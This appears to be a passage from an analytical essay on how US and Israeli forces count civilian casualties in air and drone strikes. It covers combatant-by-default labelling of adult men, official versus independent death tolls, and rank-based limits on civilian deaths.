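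On 17 March 2011, three months before Brennan's speech, a CIA drone strike killed an estimated 42 people in the Pakistani town of Datta Khel. They had gathered for a jirga, a tribal meeting, to settle a mining dispute. Woods reports that dozens of elders and local policemen died, along with a small number of Taliban. An anonymous US official described the dead as heavily armed men who had acted like al-Qaeda-linked militants. Pakistan protested to the US ambassador, who passed its concerns to the highest levels in Washington.

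All the civilians who died at Datta Khel were adult men, and Woods suggests that officials may have discounted them for that reason. A foreign government had told officials in its protest that the men were civilians, but under the method described in the Times, someone still had to decide whether that complaint amounted to "explicit intelligence" of innocence. If the standard was strict enough, the count of civilian deaths could stay at zero no matter how many complaints arrived.

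The default cannot fully explain Brennan's claim. The Bureau later put the number of civilians killed in the period at 76, including eight children and two women. Excluding every adult man from that count would still leave those ten. Officials must have missed or rejected the reports of their deaths for some other reason, unless they mistook some of the boys for men.

Landay reviewed leaked US intelligence reports for McClatchy Newspapers in *Obama's drone war kills 'others,' not just al Qaida leaders*. For the year to September 2011, the reports recorded 95 strikes in Pakistan, up to 482 deaths and one civilian casualty. They described some of the dead only as "other militants" or "foreign fighters". In *Refining the Obama Administration's Drone Strike Narrative*, Zenko examined classified assessments of 114 strikes that NBC News had obtained. He considered a total of one civilian plausible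 only if the government was counting all military-aged males as combatants.

The one recorded civilian died on 22 April 2011, two months before Brennan spoke, so his statement was wrong even by the government's own records. Woods and Serle (2013) compare that entry with other accounts of the same strike, which hit a house before dawn and killed at least 25 people. Seven media organisations reported at least five civilian deaths, including three children. Investigators from the Bureau and the Associated Press went to the area and confirmed that women and children had died. Counting men as combatants by default does not explain why the government's records left out children. Officials may not have known who was in the house, or may have distrusted local witnesses.

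### The 2016 figures and the government's denial

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published the government's own totals in 2016, four years after the Times article. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* covers 473 strikes between January 2009 and December 2015, excluding those in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. ODNI put combatant deaths at 2,372 to 2,581 and non-combatant deaths at 64 to 116, or roughly 2 to 5 per cent of the total.

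In a footnote, ODNI responds to Becker and Shane's 2012 report without naming it. ODNI writes that males of military age may be non-combatants and that the government does not treat "all military-aged males in the vicinity of a target" as combatants. This is compatible with their report, which included an exception for men whom later intelligence cleared. The denial would be true even if the government cleared only one man in a hundred.

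ODNI's release also states that its non-combatant range includes dead people whom the government had an "insufficient basis" for calling combatants. This is harder to reconcile with the Times's 2012 report, because it means that people of uncertain status were counted by default as civilians rather than as combatants. The government may have changed the rule, since ODNI writes that its review processes "have evolved over time". Or reviewers may have followed the rule all along but needed little evidence to consider the basis sufficient. The release has no yearly breakdown, which might have shown a change.

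ODNI's definition of a non-combatant also affects the total. It excludes members of an enemy force and people taking a direct part in hostilities, as the law of armed conflict would suggest. It also excludes anyone "targetable in the exercise of U.S. national self-defense". An outside investigator might not recognise that category, and so could agree with ODNI on every fact about a dead man but still classify him differently.

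### What the gap with independent counts can prove

Serle reports that the Bureau counted 380 to 801 civilian deaths over the same seven years, around six times the official range. ODNI acknowledged that estimates from non-governmental organisations ran from more than 200 to slightly more than 900. It gave several possible reasons for the gap: the government had intelligence that outsiders lacked, it could show that some supposed civilians belonged to armed groups, and militants planted false stories in the local press.

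Serle points out that the two sides' minimum totals for everyone killed, civilian or not, are much closer, at 2,753 for the Bureau and 2,436 for the government. This could mean that both counted the same bodies and labelled them differently, or that they agreed about the combatants and the government left out about 300 dead civilians. The second explanation fits just as well because the totals differ by 317 and the minimum civilian counts (380 and 64) differ by 316. This near-match may be a coincidence, since minimums from hundreds of separate strikes don't subtract neatly, but it means that similar totals cannot prove relabelling.

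Comparisons of single strikes are more useful. Woods (2016) names two that seem to be missing from the official non-combatant total: Datta Khel, where he counts at least 35 civilian deaths, and a cruise missile strike in Yemen in December 2009 that killed 41 civilians, 22 of them children. He argues that these two strikes killed more civilians than the government admitted in total. His counts add up to 76, above the low end of the official range but below the high end of 116, so the totals alone don't prove that both strikes are missing.

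| Strike | US record or statement | Independent count of civilians | Could a default for men explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, December 2009 | Apparently not in the 2016 non-combatant total | 41, including 22 children | Not for the children |
| Datta Khel, March 2011 | "Heavily armed men" | At least 35, all adult men | Yes |
| North Waziristan, April 2011 | One civilian | At least five, including three children | Only in part |

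The independent counts have a weakness too, because they rely heavily on press reports. The Intercept (2014) complained that most large Western outlets kept calling unidentified victims "militants" even after the Times revealed how officials used the word. If a local official calls a dead farmer a militant and a news agency repeats it, the farmer may be counted as one in a tally based on news reports. This error would make the Bureau's civilian count too low, while the planted stories that ODNI mentions would make it too high.

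Only a list of strikes and names could settle most of these cases, and the government did not publish one. Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Intercept for *Obama Administration Finally Releases Its Dubious Drone Death Toll* (2016) that the government's death toll was hard to believe because it was lower than all independent assessments. Her colleague Jameel Jaffer asked for the date, place and casualties of every strike, with the status of each person killed. He said officials should also tell the public when they cannot say whom they have killed.

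The gap was smaller for 2016, when there were far fewer deaths. Purkiss (2017) reports that the government counted one non-combatant killed in 53 strikes that year, while the Bureau counted four to six civilians killed in 49 strikes.

### The Drone Papers and the EKIA label

In October 2015 The Intercept published leaked military documents that it called the Drone Papers. PBS's *Whistleblower comes forward with documents* reports that drones killed more than 200 people in one US operation in north-eastern Afghanistan between January 2012 and February 2013, and that 35 of them were the intended targets. Mother Jones (2015) reports that nearly 90 per cent of the people killed in one five-month period were not the intended targets.

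Some of the unintended dead may have been lawful targets, such as a bodyguard who died beside his commander, so these figures don't mean that nearly 90 per cent of the dead were civilians. According to PBS, the documents appear to show that the military labelled everyone the strikes killed as enemy killed in action (EKIA), including the 165 or more people who were not the intended targets.

*The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) quotes The Intercept's anonymous source on how a dead person could avoid being labeled an EKIA. There had to be evidence that the person was not a military-aged male, or that he was one but not an unlawful enemy combatant. Without that evidence, the source said, there was "no question" that he would be labeled an EKIA. If the military applied this rule to the Afghan operation and never found such evidence, its records would show more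 than 200 enemies killed and no civilians, regardless of who the other 165 were.

The source's rule closely resembles the one in the Times, and it is useful support because it comes from military documents, whereas the Times article described the CIA's counting. The documents contain the numbers and the label, but the explanation of the label comes from the person who leaked them. Together they are good evidence that the category could lower the civilian count and that at least one insider understood this. They don't give the military's reason for choosing the rule, and a casualty limit is not part of the account.

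### How the default enters before a strike

Officers can make the same assumption while the men are still alive. In the campaign against ISIS, crews watching a building typed into their chat a "slant", three numbers for the men, women and children they had seen. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, gives the example of "bldg slant 4/1/3" for four men, one woman and three children.

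The slant records people's sex and age but not how many are civilians, so an officer who needs a civilian-casualty estimate has to work one out. Suppose the crew sees four men, a woman and three children. If the men are fighters, the estimate is four. If nobody knows who the men are and the officer treats them as civilians, it is eight. With a limit of five, the local commander can approve a strike on these eight people in the first case but must ask for higher approval in the second.

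Khan describes a strike in Mosul on 13 January 2017. The Pentagon released the chat from the strike but blacked out the slant. The military believed four ISIS fighters were in the building, and the strike team reported no civilians nearby, but three families were sheltering there. Reviewers later counted eight civilians dead and eight "enemies". Without the slant, nobody outside the military can tell whether the crew saw the families' men and took them for the fighters, or did not see the families at all.

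Khan's documents also include a case in which reviewers applied the opposite default. After a February 2017 strike on a suspected car bomb in Mosul, they accepted that there had been civilian casualties because nothing indicated that five people near the car "had been or could be positively identified as combatants". Reviewers in the ISIS campaign therefore did not always require proof of innocence, regardless of the CIA's practice in Pakistan a few years earlier.

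The most detailed public record of reclassification comes from a 2010 US air strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, that killed at least 16 civilians in three vehicles. Holder analyses the transcript of about four hours of the Predator drone crew's conversations. At first the crew called the people "individuals", "passengers" and "guys". Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* places the switch to "MAMs" (military-aged males) at 5.34 a.m., when the pilot and the sensor operator both thought they saw a man with a rifle, although none of the passengers was armed.

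Three minutes later, image analysts in Florida reported at least one child. The crew doubted it, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quick to report children but slow to report a rifle. At 7.38 he told the air controller with the ground troops that the analysts saw "21 MAMs, no females and two possible children". Holder notes that the analysts' first report did not include the word "possible". The controller asked whether these were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed about twelve, then said "adolescents or teens", and the pilot settled on early teens. By 7.40 the controller was saying that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, and the crew agreed.

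Nothing on the ground had changed in those two minutes. The army's own investigation criticised the crew for not passing on assessments that could have prevented the strike. Holder argues that the crew did not knowingly mislabel children. They were already sure that the vehicles carried Taliban and had to find what the rules required for an attack, so they read unclear pictures in whatever way kept the strike possible. The transcript therefore shows that relabelling, under pressure that favoured it, removed an obstacle to the strike, which was the requirement to identify a hostile force. It does not show that anyone knew the label was false, and the exchanges mention no numerical limit. Holder also warns that no comparable records exist to show how common such exchanges are.

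Age is hard to judge from the air, even when nobody has a motive to misjudge it. *Above the Law* (2023) describes an Israeli attack in Gaza on 16 July 2014 that killed four children and injured four others. Drone operators had identified the children as Hamas operatives, and military investigators blamed a misreading of the drone's images.

### Targeting unnamed men by their behaviour

A "signature strike" targets the unidentified men themselves. MERIP's *Anatomy of the US Targeted Killing Policy* (2012) quotes a definition of signature strikes as attacks on "groups of men" who show characteristics associated with terrorism but whose identities the attacker doesn't know. Becker and Shane report that Obama approved such strikes in Pakistan on training camps and suspicious compounds. Landay, citing the leaked records, adds that the targets included vehicles that had visited the site of an earlier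 drone attack or had driven between compounds linked to militant groups.

Planners leave targets out of the civilian casualty estimate, so if they mistake ten labourers for trainees, they leave out all ten. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how reliably the signature identifies combatants.

Some State Department officials thought the CIA's signatures were too loose. They joked that the agency would see "three guys doing jumping jacks" and call it a training camp, and sceptics pointed out that men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be bombmakers or farmers. Even a rifle is weak evidence in Pakistan's tribal areas. Landay notes that Pashtun men there have carried weapons for centuries and that militants dress like everyone else.

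Obama at first refused to allow signature strikes in Yemen. By 2012 the Defense Department could target people there whose names it did not know, under the new label "Terrorist Attack Disruption Strikes". Officials told Becker and Shane that the criteria were tighter and required evidence of a threat to the United States. But they kept the details secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much changed besides the name.

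### Areas where presence makes a person hostile

A commander can also treat everyone in an area as a combatant. Kubovich (2024), *'No Civilians–Everyone's a Terrorist'*, is a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz on the Netzarim corridor, a strip that the Israeli army had cleared across Gaza. Soldiers and officers, most of them unnamed, described a line north of the corridor that appeared on no map and in no official order. "Anyone who enters is shot," a senior officer said. A fighter recalled that after troops killed an unarmed boy of about 16, his battalion commander said, "Anyone crossing the line is a terrorist, no exceptions, no civilians."

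This rule did not exempt women. An officer said that the division's commander regarded every woman as "a scout, or a man in disguise" and treated cyclists as terrorists' collaborators. A reservist in another division described a helicopter firing a missile at an adult and two children who had crossed the line.

Kubovich also reports a rare check of these labels. The army announced that one division had killed more than 200 militants. Soldiers were supposed to photograph the bodies and send the pictures to intelligence officers, who confirmed ten of the 200 as known Hamas operatives, according to an officer in the division's command. The other 190 may have included fighters, since intelligence officers would not know every fighter's face, but the announcement counted them all as militants.

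If these accounts are accurate, the category lowered the recorded number of civilians, and at least some of those using it knew that. The soldiers learned within hours that the boy was a civilian, but their commander still congratulated them on killing a terrorist. One officer suggested that published casualty figures had turned killing into "a competition between units", which is a reason to inflate the number of enemies. Nobody in the article mentions a limit on civilian deaths that the label helped to satisfy.

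The Israeli army denied the statements that soldiers attributed to the division's commander. It said that its forces in the corridor followed established procedures and orders from the highest level of command, attacked only military objectives and took many steps to reduce harm to non-combatants. In a separate interview reported by Common Dreams, a reservist from the same division, also speaking anonymously, described a similar order to kill anyone who passed an "imaginary line".

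### The presumption of civilian status

Counting military-aged males as combatants by default is the opposite of the legal default. Article 50 of the 1977 treaty known as Additional Protocol I requires parties to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt. States disagree about how much doubt is needed for the rule to apply. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the rule applied only where substantial doubt remained after a commander had assessed the available information.

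The United States has not joined the treaty, and editions of the Defense Department's law of war manual before July 2023 stated that customary law contained no legal presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision replaced that passage with the presumption of protection described earlier. The revision came eleven years after the Times article, so it cannot show what rule the officials in that article believed bound them.

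None of these texts permits attacking a man because he is of fighting age. Gabor Rona, a former legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told ProPublica that he had never before heard the idea that being in a certain place at a certain age "in and of itself can make you targetable". His objection concerns who can be targeted, while the Times report described how officials counted men after killing them. The presumption applies to the decision to attack, and Article 50 does not regulate what a government records afterwards.

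A government could therefore follow the legal presumption before a strike and use the opposite default after it. If a known commander were in the house with the seven unidentified men, a lawyer applying the presumption would weigh seven expected civilian deaths against the value of killing him, and might approve the strike. If the counters then recorded every man as a combatant, the statistics would show eight combatants killed and no civilians, even though no one had learned anything new about the seven men.

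### Sex and age as evidence

Researchers have asked why the default falls on men in particular. The political scientist Sarah Shoker has written a book on military-aged males in counterinsurgency and drone warfare. AOAV's *Military age males in US drone strikes* summarises her argument that closeness to a suspect counts as a sign of guilt only for men and boys. If a man and a woman were in a car with a suspect, the woman would usually still be counted as a civilian unless someone had evidence against her. Both passengers are equally close to the suspect, so closeness can't explain why they are treated differently.

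Much of the writing on this subject relies on the same few words from the Times. MERIP, Zenko and *Sex and drone strikes* all quote them as evidence of how the government counted, but these repetitions add no independent support. MERIP and Zenko also change the meaning by tying the rule to signature strikes, whereas Becker and Shane described a method for any "strike zone". The independent evidence is more limited: the official who spoke to ProPublica, the Drone Papers and their source, and the improbably low civilian count in the leaked CIA records.

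Supporters of the default can rightly reply that most fighters in these wars were men, so an analyst who ignored sex would be throwing away evidence. But the fact that most fighters are men doesn't establish that most men are fighters. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on the base rate, which here means the share of fighters among the people present.

If every fighter is a military-aged male, the chance that a given man of that age is a fighter is:

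Chance = fighters ÷ (fighters + civilian men of military age)

The table uses invented figures for a site with 100 people, where a quarter of the civilians are men of military age. The recorded civilian count is the true civilian count minus these men, because the default classifies them all as combatants.

| Fighters among 100 people | Civilian men of military age | Chance that a given man is a fighter | True count | Recorded count |
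|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 14% | 96 | 72 |
| 20 | 20 | 50% | 80 | 60 |
| 60 | 10 | 86% | 40 | 30 |

In a village with four fighters, the default is wrong about six men in seven. At a site where 60 of the 100 people are fighters, it is right about six men in seven. Officials seem to have had the second situation in mind when they spoke of bomb factories and convoys. The recorded civilian count is a quarter too low in every row, because the undercount depends on the share of civilians who are men, not on how accurate the default is for men as a group. At a meeting that only men attend, such as the one in Datta Khel, the recorded civilian count is always zero.

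Counting every unidentified man as a civilian would also produce errors, overstating the civilian total by 4 in the first row, 20 in the second and 60 in the third. The combatant default understates it by 24, 20 and 10. If the only aim is the most accurate total, the better default depends on whether fighters outnumber civilian men. If the aim is to enforce a limit, the two errors have different consequences. Overstating the count makes a higher authority review a strike that might have been able to go ahead locally, while understating it lets a strike avoid that review.

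Field reporting by the Associated Press, cited by Serle, found that ten strikes in Pakistan had killed 138 militants and 56 civilians. If half of those civilians were men of military age, 138 of the 166 dead men were militants, so counting them all as combatants would have classified about 83 per cent of them correctly. It would also have cut the civilian count from 56 to 28. These figures give only a rough idea of the real proportions, because ten strikes are too few to represent the whole campaign and the one-half share is assumed.

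Government records could supply a better base rate, but only if the people keeping them identify the dead. Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, recalled reading reports of 12 or 15 "insurgents" killed and thinking that nobody could know that: "They could be insurgents, they could be cooks." If analysts record every unidentified man as a combatant, their records will show that nearly all the men in strike zones were combatants. The default will then seem accurate to anyone who checks it against those records, even if half the men were civilians.

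## Higher limits for higher-ranking targets

Reclassifying the target can bring a strike within the casualty limit even if everyone nearby keeps the same classification. If an armed force accepts more civilian deaths for a more important enemy, moving the target up a class raises the limit without changing the casualty estimate.

Suppose planners expect a bomb on a house to kill 12 civilians. The table shows the result under three limits. The top and bottom figures match those given by a US officer, and the middle one is invented.

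| Class of the target | Limit | Casualty estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level commander | 0 | 12 | Needs higher approval |
| Mid-level commander | 15 | 12 | Within the limit |
| Top leader | 30 | 12 | Within the limit |

To bring this strike within a limit of zero by relabelling bystanders, planners would need a reason to reclassify all 12 of them. Raising the target's recorded rank to qualify for a higher limit takes only one entry, and it is harder to spot. A reviewer can look for casualty estimates that fell although the bomb and the aim point stayed the same, but changing the target's rank leaves the estimate at 12.

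The law gives some support to such a scale, since killing a general may bring a larger military advantage than killing a sentry, but it doesn't assign numbers to ranks. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) discusses whether an attacker may accept five, ten or twenty civilian deaths for a mid-level commander, and concludes that no quota could fit every case.

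### The American scale

Peter Gersten, the retired Air Force officer who described the origin of the US limit, told Defense Daily that different high-value targets had different non-combatant casualty cut-off values (NCVs). The value was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Gersten gives no figures for the ranks in between, and doesn't explain who graded targets or on what evidence. His account is good evidence that a target's class set the limit and that officers knew this, but he doesn't mention anyone choosing a class to get a higher limit.

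The threshold of 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq seems to have varied less with the target's rank, since Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* describes it as covering all targets. When the same limit applies to every target, assigning a target a higher rank does not change who must approve the strike, although it may help persuade that person.

Rank is also an uncertain guide to military advantage. Business Insider summarises research by Rex Rivolo, a former pilot who compared Iraqi neighbourhoods in the 30 days before and after the death of an insurgent commander based there. Younger men eager to prove themselves quickly replaced the dead commanders, and bomb attacks within three kilometres of the commander's base rose by 40 per cent over the following days. Violence may have been rising there anyway, but if the killings caused the increase, the higher limit brought less military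 advantage than those who set it assumed.

The terms for middle ranks are also imprecise. In March 2007 US aircraft dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on a village in Kapisa province, Afghanistan, and killed nine members of one family. CBS News' *Bombing Afghanistan* (2007) reports that the father of the one surviving boy, who was not there, was accused of being a local Taliban leader. Marc Garlasco, the former Pentagon targeting chief, called him "a mid-level thug". Both descriptions could fit the same man, but a planner might put a "leader" and a "thug" in different classes. The bombing followed a rocket attack on a US base, and the CBS account does not indicate that the father's rank helped get it approved.

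A target's importance can also depend on which command is hunting him. A NATO spokesman in Kabul told Salon (*When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?*, 2007) that NATO had a "zero tolerance" policy on civilian casualties in planned strikes, including those on Taliban leaders. He said NATO's standards were stricter than those of the separate US mission in Afghanistan because counterterrorism was not NATO's job.

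### When the leader is somewhere else

A limit of 30 for a top leader makes sense only if the leader is in the building. The number of civilians a force should expect to kill for each leader it kills is:

Civilian deaths per leader killed = casualty estimate ÷ chance that the leader is there

If each strike is expected to kill 12 civilians and has a one-in-four chance of killing the leader, a series of strikes would kill an average of 48 civilians per leader killed. That is more than the limit of 30 appears to allow, even though each strike is well within it.

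According to Human Rights Watch, the United States launched 50 air strikes at Iraqi leaders in 2003 and killed none of the intended targets. The four strikes its researchers investigated killed 42 civilians. Planners relied heavily on intercepted satellite phones, which they could locate only to within 100 metres, and it was unclear how they connected a phone to a person. On 5 April, US forces bombed a house in Basra to try to kill Ali Hassan al-Majid, the general known as "Chemical Ali". The strike killed 17 civilians, and Coalition forces captured al-Majid alive that August. Human Rights Watch suggests that commanders may have approved the strike because of his perceived military value.

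If planners wrongly believe that a leader is holding a phone, the strike gets the same higher civilian-casualty limit as if they had deliberately reclassified whoever is really there as a leader. Human Rights Watch attributes the 2003 failures to bad intelligence and haste, and its findings do not suggest that anyone named a leader to make a strike easier to approve.

### Requests to exceed the limit

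Planners who cannot meet a limit can ask for permission to exceed it. During the campaign against ISIS, Gersten took his requests for an NCV of 14 or 15 to his immediate superior, General MacFarland, who grew tired of them and told him to call Central Command. By Gersten's account, General Austin agreed "100 times out of 100", neither general ever questioned him, and both told him to make the proportionality judgement himself.

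"100 times out of 100" is a figure of speech from one man's memory, and it covers only the requests he chose to make. An officer who expects a refusal may never ask the general, so a limit can prevent strikes even when superiors approve every request they receive.

Defense Daily also quotes people who thought the limits worked this way. Sarah Holewinski, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the NCV a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about civilian casualties. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians. David Deptula, the retired general who helped run the 2001 air campaign, objected that a value of zero prolongs a war and gives a group like ISIS more time to commit atrocities.

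Senior officers have sometimes refused to approve strikes. After a US strike on a Baghdad bunker killed about 288 sheltering Iraqis in February 1991, General Norman Schwarzkopf personally reviewed every proposed target. According to Salon, he reportedly called off some strikes. The recent mistake may have made him a stricter reviewer than a general who is phoned at night for approval.

### Did anyone refuse a request in 2003?

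The claim that Washington approved every high-casualty strike in the Iraq invasion rests on the account of Michael Moseley, the Air Force general in Andrew Cockburn's book. He reported at least 50 requests for approval and no refusals. Other accounts give different numbers.

Garlasco told Salon that planners began with about 300 targets whose casualty estimates were over 30. The Air Force changed bomb angles, fuzes and bomb sizes and "got that number down to about 25". He said the authorities approved all of these except two buildings that housed foreign journalists, the Al-Rasheed hotel and the Ministry of Information. A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that staff briefed a list of 24 to 28 high-casualty targets "all the way to Bush", and that US forces hit 20 of them.

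Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009) reprints a question that Senator John Kerry put to the Pentagon in 2009. Citing the New York Times of 20 July 2003, Kerry said that Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any strike expected to kill 50 or more civilians, and that he had approved over 50 strikes expected to kill up to 50 civilians each. The Pentagon's answer is classified.

| Account | Strikes | Approval needed at | Outcome |
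|---|---|---|---|
| Moseley, in Business Insider | At least 50 requests | 30 deaths | None refused |
| Garlasco, in Salon | About 25 after changes | 30 deaths | All but two approved |
| Official, in Human Rights Watch | 24 to 28 on a list | Not given | 20 hit |
| Kerry, in Common Dreams | Over 50 approved | 50 deaths | Refusals not mentioned |

Kerry's threshold of 50 is probably wrong, because most strikes expected to kill "up to 50" would not have needed Rumsfeld's approval under it. Human Rights Watch cites a Washington Post article from the same day for a threshold of 30, which matches the figure from Garlasco and Gersten.

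The other accounts may describe different sets of strikes. Garlasco and the Central Command official were speaking of targets planned before the war, while Moseley's total may include the 50 hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders. That would explain why his figure is about twice theirs. It would also make his figure less reliable, because a Defense Department source told Human Rights Watch that Central Command did not make adequate casualty estimates for all of the leadership strikes, and without an adequate estimate nobody could know whether a strike was over the limit.

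Washington approved nearly every request, but planners did not request approval for every high-casualty strike they first proposed. If Garlasco's figures are right, about 275 of the original 300 targets left the high-casualty group before anyone asked Rumsfeld or Bush. The Central Command official said that planners had thrown out many aim points and reduced the expected casualties at many others. The threshold thus seems to have had most of its effect before the approval stage. The number of lives this saved is less certain, since Garlasco says the estimates relied on old census data.

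### Limits by rank in Gaza

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, reported that in the first weeks of the Gaza war the Israeli army set limits on civilian deaths according to the target's rank. Two intelligence sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior Hamas operative marked by Lavender, an AI system that scored people as suspected militants. Previously it had allowed none when killing low-ranking militants. The sources said that on several occasions the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a battalion or brigade commander.

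One of them, quoted in Dawn, said of the strike on the commander of the Shuja'iya Battalion on 2 December 2023, "we knew that we would kill over 100 civilians". This is direct evidence of what planners expected, which a death toll alone cannot provide. In a later +972 Magazine investigation, *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, 15 officers from Israeli military intelligence and the Shin Bet security service described the hunt for commanders in tunnels. The army authorised "triple-digit numbers" of civilian deaths for senior commanders, and it bombed residential areas heavily when it did not know exactly where the commanders were. As in Iraq, the target's rank justified the higher number even when his location was in doubt.

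The New York Times published its own investigation on 26 December 2024. It found that immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of targets where up to 20 civilians might die, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024). The Jerusalem Post reports that officers could previously risk up to five civilians and, rarely, ten. The change also let the military attack militants at home among their families, rather than waiting until they were alone outside. Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct 7* (2024) reports that senior commanders occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders that could endanger more than 100 civilians.

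The two investigations agree closely on the numbers but differ on how the lower limit worked. +972 described it as a limit for strikes on junior operatives, while the Times described it as a limit on the strikes that officers could approve, covering many kinds of target.

The Israeli military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war* reports that the military said its forces had consistently fought within the law. An anonymous senior officer told the Times that military leaders had changed the rules because they believed Israel faced an existential threat.

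The Times also found that the military had set a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk, and soon lifted it. A limit per strike doesn't cap that total. Under a limit of 20 per strike, 50 strikes in a day could endanger 1,000 civilians without anyone seeking higher approval. With a hypothetical daily limit of 200, ten such strikes would use up the allowance. Moving one target into a class that permits 100 deaths could use half of it, so officers with other targets waiting would have a reason to question that target's rank. Without a daily limit, moving him to the higher class would not reduce the allowance for their other strikes.

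Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that the Times used Airwars' records of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. These figures are consistent with a higher limit, but they count actual deaths, and some of the strikes may have killed far more people than planners expected.

### Jabalia and the war against ISIS

The Israeli strikes on the Jabalia refugee camp in late October 2023 offer a comparison with US practice. Manea (2023) gives an early toll of at least 195 dead and more than 700 injured. Israel said it had attacked Hamas commanders and a vast tunnel complex and killed many fighters. It named Ibrahim Biari, who it said had helped plan and carry out the 7 October attack, and the head of Hamas's anti-tank forces.

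Lattimer, who heads the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, concluded from the attack that Israel's tolerance for civilian casualties was "multiples greater" than that of the United States in the war against ISIS (*Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, 2023). According to Lawfare, his comparison drew on the battle for Mosul.

The reported limits follow the same pattern. The highest limit Gersten mentions requesting against ISIS is 15, while the Israeli sources describe a limit of more than 100 for one commander. However, Gersten's superiors would apparently have approved more than 15.

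Death tolls are a weaker basis for the comparison because they can differ from what planners expected. The al-Jadidah strike in Mosul also killed more than 100 civilians, but because of an intelligence failure rather than a willingness to accept 100 deaths. Inferring Israel's tolerance from Jabalia requires knowing how many deaths its planners expected. Their estimate was probably high, since the attack was on a crowded refugee camp, but it is not public.

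The value of the target is also disputed. If the attack was meant to kill one commander, nearly all the deaths must be weighed against the advantage of killing him. If it was also meant to destroy a tunnel complex and kill a large group of fighters, the expected advantage was greater and fewer of the dead were civilians. Even if half of the 195 dead were fighters, nearly 100 were civilians.

Israeli officials reject the wider comparison. Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* records their claim that civilian harm in Gaza is broadly consistent with, or even lower than, that in other recent conflicts, including the campaign against ISIS. They blame Hamas for placing itself among civilians. Because their claim is about harm across a whole war and Lattimer's is about what a force will accept in one attack, evidence for one does not settle the other.

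### Raising a limit, exceeding it and inflating a rank

An armed force that wants to carry out the strike expected to kill 12 civilians can raise the limit for everyone, grant an exception for this strike, or record the target as more important than he is. The third option is reclassification, and it is the only one for which evidence is missing.

Israel raised its limit through an order that officers knew about at the time but the public did not, and the military has since acknowledged the change. Most of the US cases are exceptions that someone requested and a named superior approved. In both situations, a later investigator can find out who accepted the higher number of civilian casualties. But if an officer inflates a target's rank, the records show an ordinary strike within its limit.

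None of the officers quoted on US or Israeli limits describes overstating a target's rank to get a higher casualty limit, so this is a possibility, not a known practice. Officers may have had little need for it. Gersten could get a limit of 15 civilians with a phone call, although a call takes time. In Gaza, an officer who could already risk 20 civilians for a junior operative gained nothing by calling him a commander, unless the estimated civilian toll was above 20.

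Israeli army records offer indirect evidence on whether officers inflated targets' ranks. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes an internal list of militants the army believed it had killed. Most were junior, and the army suspected it had killed only 100 to 300 of the 750 senior operatives named in the database. If officers had routinely inflated ranks and the database had kept those ranks, more of the dead should appear as senior. But staff may have corrected an inflated rank after the man's death, or never copied it from the strike request.

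A better test would compare the rank in each strike request with the rank that intelligence staff recorded before anyone proposed the strike. Some upgrades would be legitimate, such as when a deputy replaces a commander who has died. Legitimate upgrades should occur at all levels of expected civilian harm. If upgrades were concentrated among strikes whose estimated harm exceeded the limit for the lower rank, that would suggest officers were changing ranks to get strikes approved.

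## Labelling a strike so that the limit does not apply

A casualty limit affects a strike only if someone compares the strike's estimated casualties with the limit. Under the US procedure described earlier, a planned bombing of a house requires that comparison. If an officer orders the same bombing to protect soldiers under fire, the procedure cannot delay it. The people in the house and the target's rank are the same in both cases, and only the officer's stated reason for the strike differs.

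### The exceptions for self-defence and direct fire

The Joint Chiefs of Staff write in their 2015 instruction that the estimation method does not limit a commander's "inherent right of self-defense", including when there are "troops in contact", meaning soldiers already fighting the enemy. The commander must be responding to a hostile act (an attack) or demonstrated hostile intent (the threat of an imminent attack), and the nature, duration and scope of the force should not exceed what a decisive response requires. Proportionality still applies, but the commander does not have to refer the decision to a higher headquarters, whatever the estimated number of civilian casualties.

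The other exception depends on the weapon. Commanders need no estimate for direct-fire weapons, such as tank and aircraft guns, which a gunner aims straight at the target. The Joint Chiefs explain that the danger to bystanders from these weapons comes from where the rounds land, not from the warhead's explosive effects, which the method is built to predict. That reason is technical, and nothing in the instruction suggests that anyone wrote the exemption to get around a limit. But when a crew could use either a bomb or a gun, its choice also determines whether anyone has to estimate casualties.

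The table shows a strike on a house where planners would expect 12 civilian casualties, under a limit of 3. The figures are invented.

| How the officer orders the strike | Role of the estimate | Result under the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Planned attack with a bomb | Required | Needs higher approval |
| Bomb dropped in self-defence | Cannot restrict the response | Local commander may order it |
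| Attack with a 105 mm aircraft gun | Not required | Local commander may order it |

The rules of engagement for a particular operation may add checks to the second and third rows.

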